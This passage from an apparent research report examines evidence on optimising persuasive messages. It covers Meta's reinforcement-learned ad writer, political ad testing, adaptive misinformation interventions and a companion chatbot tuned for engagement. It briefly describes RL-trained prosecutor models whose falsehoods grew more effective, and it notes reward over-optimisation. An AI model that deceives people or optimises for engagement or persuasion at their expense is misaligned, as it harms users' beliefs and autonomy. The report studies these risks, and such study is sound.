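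A model that is only told to fabricate gets no feedback on which falsehoods help, and in the British experiment its accuracy barely fell. The trained prosecutors had 100 rounds of feedback, which could make the most effective falsehoods more common. An experiment with human listeners that trained the persuader in the same way might therefore find a larger benefit from lying than the British one did.

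These explanations make it risky to treat the courtroom result as a discovery about human psychology or to dismiss it as a quirk of language models. A promise that evidence is genuine would also mislead people if they believed it.

Showing the prosecutors' messages to human jurors would help separate the explanations. Training raised Qwen3-4B's effect on the stubborn juror by 37 percentage points. If a quarter of that carried over to people, and their responses had a standard deviation of 20 points, about 75 people for each version of the prosecutor would be enough to detect the effect. The test would cost roughly $500 in wages. Repeating it without the promise that the evidence is true would show how much of the gain depended on that promise.

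## Advertising and political campaigns as searches on live audiences

Testing messages costs much less when people are going to see messages anyway. Advertisers and political campaigns show different versions of an ad to real audiences, keep the ones that do best, and repeat the process. These industries have had the money and the motive to find any short message that could exploit a serious weakness most people share.

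### Training ad text on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model, AdLlama, to write ads that more people click on. AdLlama suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can run up to five versions, and Meta's system then shows people the ones that perform best.

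The training data came from an older tool that let advertisers try several of their own texts in the same ad. The picture, title and target audience stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute a difference in click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) to the text. They kept English texts with at least 2,000 views each, formed about seven million pairs, and labeled the text with the higher rate in each pair. They then trained a reward model to score the texts so that the first score minus the second gave the log-odds that the first text would have the higher rate, as in Chatbot Arena's ranking formula.

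The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Noise in the clicks accounts for part of its error. If two texts had true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, the better one would be ahead only about 64% of the time after 2,000 views of each, so even a perfect predictor would often seem to be wrong.

To train the writer, the researchers started with a seven-billion-weight model that had learned to imitate good ads. They used a policy-gradient method to maximise

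predicted score − β × divergence from the starting model − α × length

The researchers added the length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write overly long ads, much as Chatbot Arena voters favoured long answers. They also saw over-optimisation, as the predicted score kept rising after the ads had started to become repetitive or irrelevant. They therefore used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose an earlier version of the model.

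For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the model that only imitated good ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Dividing each group's total clicks by its total views gives a gain of 13%, from 3.04% to 3.44%.

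Better writing may not explain all of the gain, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from. But advertisers could ignore the suggestions, and the rates include ads they wrote themselves, so the effect of an AdLlama text on its own could be larger than the average.

This is the clearest case so far of policy-gradient training that changed what people do outside an experiment, without a theory of why they do it. It is much weaker evidence about beliefs, because someone may click on an ad out of curiosity and come away thinking less of the product. Meta used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Meta also trained the model in a single round on old data, so the model never tried a new kind of ad and learned from the response. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeated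 rounds as the next step.

### How much political ads differ

Political campaigns measure how their ads affect something closer to belief, although most keep the results private. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on every relevant test that Swayable, an American company, ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. These tests comprised 146 experiments on 617 video ads, with more than 500,000 people. Because the researchers obtained all of them, neither the campaigns nor the company could select only the flattering ones.

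In each experiment, people watched either a campaign ad or a public service announcement on a subject such as texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average effect of one ad and the standard deviation of the true effects, which the researchers estimated because measured effects differ partly by chance. The last two columns apply the best-of-n formula, assuming that effects follow a bell curve and that the campaign can tell exactly which ad is best.

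| Elections | Average effect | Spread of true effects | Gain from the best of 12 | Gain from the best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The variation in ads' effects limits how much a campaign can gain from testing. If the ads in a presidential race typically differ by only a third of a point, a campaign that could test a million of them without error would gain less than two points. Better testing can only bring the campaign closer to the best ad it already has, so to gain more it would need ads whose effects differ more.

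Real tests are too noisy to identify the best ad reliably. An average of 717 people saw each video in the presidential experiments. If their responses had a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier for conversations, each ad's measured effect would have a standard error of 0.75 points, more than twice the spread of the ads' true effects. The correlation between measured and true effects would then be about 0.41, and a campaign would get only about 41% of the gains in the table, which assume perfect choice.

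An earlier project found effects of a similar size. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points out of 100. The effect on voting was 0.7 percentage points and not statistically significant. The estimated spread of effects across ads was 0.07 scale points for favourability and two percentage points for voting. The voting figure is much larger than the one for the 2020 campaign, but it is imprecise, and the ads' measured effects did not vary significantly more than chance would produce.

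These small averages could hide large effects on particular groups if an ad won over some viewers and put off others. Coppock and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the most contested states. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. Democrats responded more to ads that favoured their own side, but Republicans did not. An exploit should affect most people in a similar way, and these ads roughly did, but their effect was tiny.

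Results from outside surveys also suggest that persuasion is difficult. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that in contests between a Republican and a Democrat, contact from a campaign almost always failed to persuade meaningful numbers of voters. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) compared actual vote shares in areas that had and hadn't received online ads, which were viewed more than 1.1 million times in total, and also found only a small effect.

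### Testing without a theory

Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether psychological theories or campaign folklore could predict which ads worked better. Assistants coded each ad for features such as its tone, messenger, intended emotion, and use of facts or testimonials. Of 39 comparisons across elections, only one was significant and in the same direction every time. In that comparison, ads that the assistants considered "pushy" improved a candidate's favourability more in both groups of 2020 elections, but the same wasn't true for vote choice.

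Within a single set of elections, the main features together explained up to 34% of the variation in favourability effects and, according to the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, up to 39% for vote choice. But a campaign couldn't have known in advance which features would matter, because the ones that predicted success in 2018 generally didn't in 2020.

This is some support for searching without a theory, since a test can find the better ad even when nobody can explain why it is better. It also counts against the existence of strong exploits. A message that exploited a permanent weakness in human judgement should keep working from one election to the next, but the advantages found in these ads seem to have depended on the candidates and events of the moment. However, the coding only covered features that somebody had thought of, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge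 that other features might predict persuasiveness more consistently.

Campaigns can still gain votes by testing which ads work best. In a simulation, Hewitt and colleagues assumed that untested ads win one vote for every $200 and that the spread of effects across ads is about half the average effect. A campaign with $1 million would gain 1,581 votes by testing its ads first, on top of the 5,000 it would have won without testing. One with $5 million would gain 15,197 on top of 25,000. The best strategy was to spend 10–13% of the budget on tests. Richer campaigns gain more because they can afford to test more ads and show the best one to more people.

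The simulation assumes that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between a survey and an election. The *Errata* put survey effects at about 100 times those in the field. If some ads hold up much better than others, a survey could easily rank the wrong one first. There is partial evidence that the rankings last. When researchers retested a set of policy ads after six months, those that had done better the first time tended to do better again.

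Campaigns have taken up this kind of testing quickly. Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. Semafor reported in 2023 that Swayable's clients also included Amazon, Meta and a brand of English muffins. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, Swayable claims to have tested ads for the great majority of battleground congressional campaigns in 2025, and cites the top tenth of ads as proof that a good message can persuade on any topic. But Swayable sells the tests, and the top tenth of any noisy set of results will look impressive partly through luck.

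Differences are also small and hard to predict in other fields. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,964 experiments on website design, in which the average change had almost no effect and the standard deviation of the effects was 0.043 standard units. They also cite a trial of 22 messages encouraging people to get a flu vaccine, all of which raised vaccination rates by between one and three percentage points.

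### Shifting people towards better messages

A test that divides people evenly among messages shows the worst message to as many people as the best. In an adaptive experiment, researchers change the division as results arrive. They show more people the messages that seem to work, but keep trying the others often enough to discover a mistake. The player in the bandit task described earlier faces the same problem, with two squares instead of messages.

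Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, looked for ways to get people to share less misinformation about COVID-19 without sharing fewer true posts. They ran the study on Facebook Messenger with 7,498 people in Kenya and 7,794 in Nigeria. They began with 40 combinations of interventions, and as responses came in, the program assigned people more often to the combinations that had worked better for earlier participants with similar characteristics. In a second stage, they evaluated the best performers, along with a rule for choosing an intervention to suit each person.

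The second stage matters because the highest-scoring of 40 messages probably owes part of its score to luck. Even if the researchers had divided all 15,292 people evenly, each combination would have had only about 380. With responses that vary by 20 points, groups of that size can reveal a difference of about four points between two combinations, but most differences between political ads are far smaller. The researchers got more from their sample by building the combinations from shared parts, so that one person's response provided evidence about several combinations.

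Warning labels and links to related articles, which social media platforms already used, had no detectable effect. The version of the study published as *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Africa* (2023) reports that tips for spotting misinformation reduced intended sharing of false posts by 7.5% compared with the control group, and a prompt to think about accuracy reduced it by 4.5%. These effects are modest, and both interventions are easy to understand. A search like this can also help people judge better if its reward depends on truth. The reward here took account of both false and true posts, so a message that made people share less of everything would not have scored well.

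Adaptive assignment makes a search more efficient, but the possible gain is still limited by how much the messages differ in effect. The search can only find the best of the 40 combinations the researchers wrote.

### Chatbots selected to keep people talking

The British experiment didn't show how a persuader would hold the attention of people who weren't being paid. Companion apps depend on solving this problem. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt by Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

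The company had 50 million records of partial conversations, each ending with a reply from a chatbot. What the user did next served as a free label. In the most successful version, a reply counted as good if the user continued the conversation and didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. The company trained a small reward model to predict this and used it to choose the highest-scoring of four candidate replies.

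The company assigned groups of new users to different reward models and followed them for 30 days to see whether they came back. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
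| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best reward model would have raised this to about 13%. The reward that made conversations longest did the least to bring people back. People may stay in a conversation that they don't much value, so a company that optimises only for length could easily fail to bring users back.

In other tests, conversation length rose by as much as 70%. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million records. Selection had a much larger effect here than it had on beliefs in the British experiment, but the chatbot was also much weaker than the models used there. It was GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, given some additional training on novels and other literature. Many of its replies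 were probably poor, so selection had plenty to remove. When the company trained reward models on users' star ratings instead, avoiding replies with one or two stars lengthened conversations far more than aiming for four stars did. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from filtering out bad replies, which a modern chatbot produces less often.

The work also calls for some caution because it is a company's account of its own product, and the text still has placeholders where some results should be. The experiments measured how long people talked and whether they returned, so they don't show whether users enjoyed the app, became dependent on it or believed what it told them. The GPT-4o update of 2025 is more recent evidence that feedback from live users can change the manner of a far more capable chatbot, though the users' ratings were only one of several changes in that update.

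Even so, the method is close to what Barnes's companion bot would require. In her scenario, the bot influences people through months of contact, and a company can train a bot to keep users talking that long without deciding to influence their opinions. Chai's experiments did not address whether this contact would change people's beliefs.

### What the long search failed to find

A sceptic could infer from this that strong exploits don't exist. Advertisers would pay enormous sums for a message that reliably made people buy, and a campaign with a message that worked as well for its candidate would win nearly every close race. Both have tested messages on vast numbers of people, and they seem to have found only slightly better ads.

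It is very unlikely that any of the 617 short political ads tested moved people by 30 points more than the rest. Just one such ad among the 292 in the 2020 presidential tests would have raised the spread of true effects to about 1.8 points, but the estimate was 0.34 and the top of its 95% interval was 0.50. The same reasoning applies to the other two groups of elections. If none of the 617 ads was that powerful, then fewer than about one in 200 ads of this kind are likely to be.

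It provides little evidence about anything rarer. Meta's data are more likely to include rarer cases, since the company trained AdLlama on about 5.5 million texts written by people. If one text in a million were an exploit, the collection would contain about five. An exploit that doubled the click-through rate would usually stand out from the other versions of the same ad after each had 2,000 views. But five texts would hardly affect a reward model trained on millions, and we can't tell from an average gain of 6.7% whether there were any. An advertiser who happened to write one would have every reason to keep using it without telling researchers.

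The main reply to the sceptic is that these searches covered a narrow range of messages. People wrote nearly all of them, and people tend to write what has worked before. Hewitt and colleagues' simulation put the cost of producing a video ad at $15,000, so a thousand candidate ads would cost $15 million before any were tested. Ads are also short and can't answer objections. A language model can write a thousand candidate messages for very little money and change its argument after every reply. In the British experiment, a conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

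The measured effects may also have been small because most viewers already knew both candidates well. Coppock and colleagues point out that they measured the effect of one more ad in a campaign that had already broadcast hundreds of thousands. The larger effects in 2018 fit this explanation, because many of those candidates were less familiar. People who have never thought about an issue could be easier to persuade than voters in the last month of a presidential race, and tests on those voters would not show this.

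AdLlama weakens the reply somewhat, because it is a language model trained by policy gradient on people's behaviour, and the gain from its ads was still modest. But the divergence penalty kept it close to ordinary advertising, it had only one round of training, and its texts were short. Chai's search covered long conversations that adapted to the user and produced much larger gains in the behaviour it rewarded, but it did not measure users' beliefs.

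So the commercial record is good evidence that short messages of the kind people already write contain no common exploit. It is weaker evidence about conversations, which companies have been searching for only a few years and mostly to change something other than belief. The closest evidence on conversations is still the British experiment, which chose among at most 20 replies at a time.
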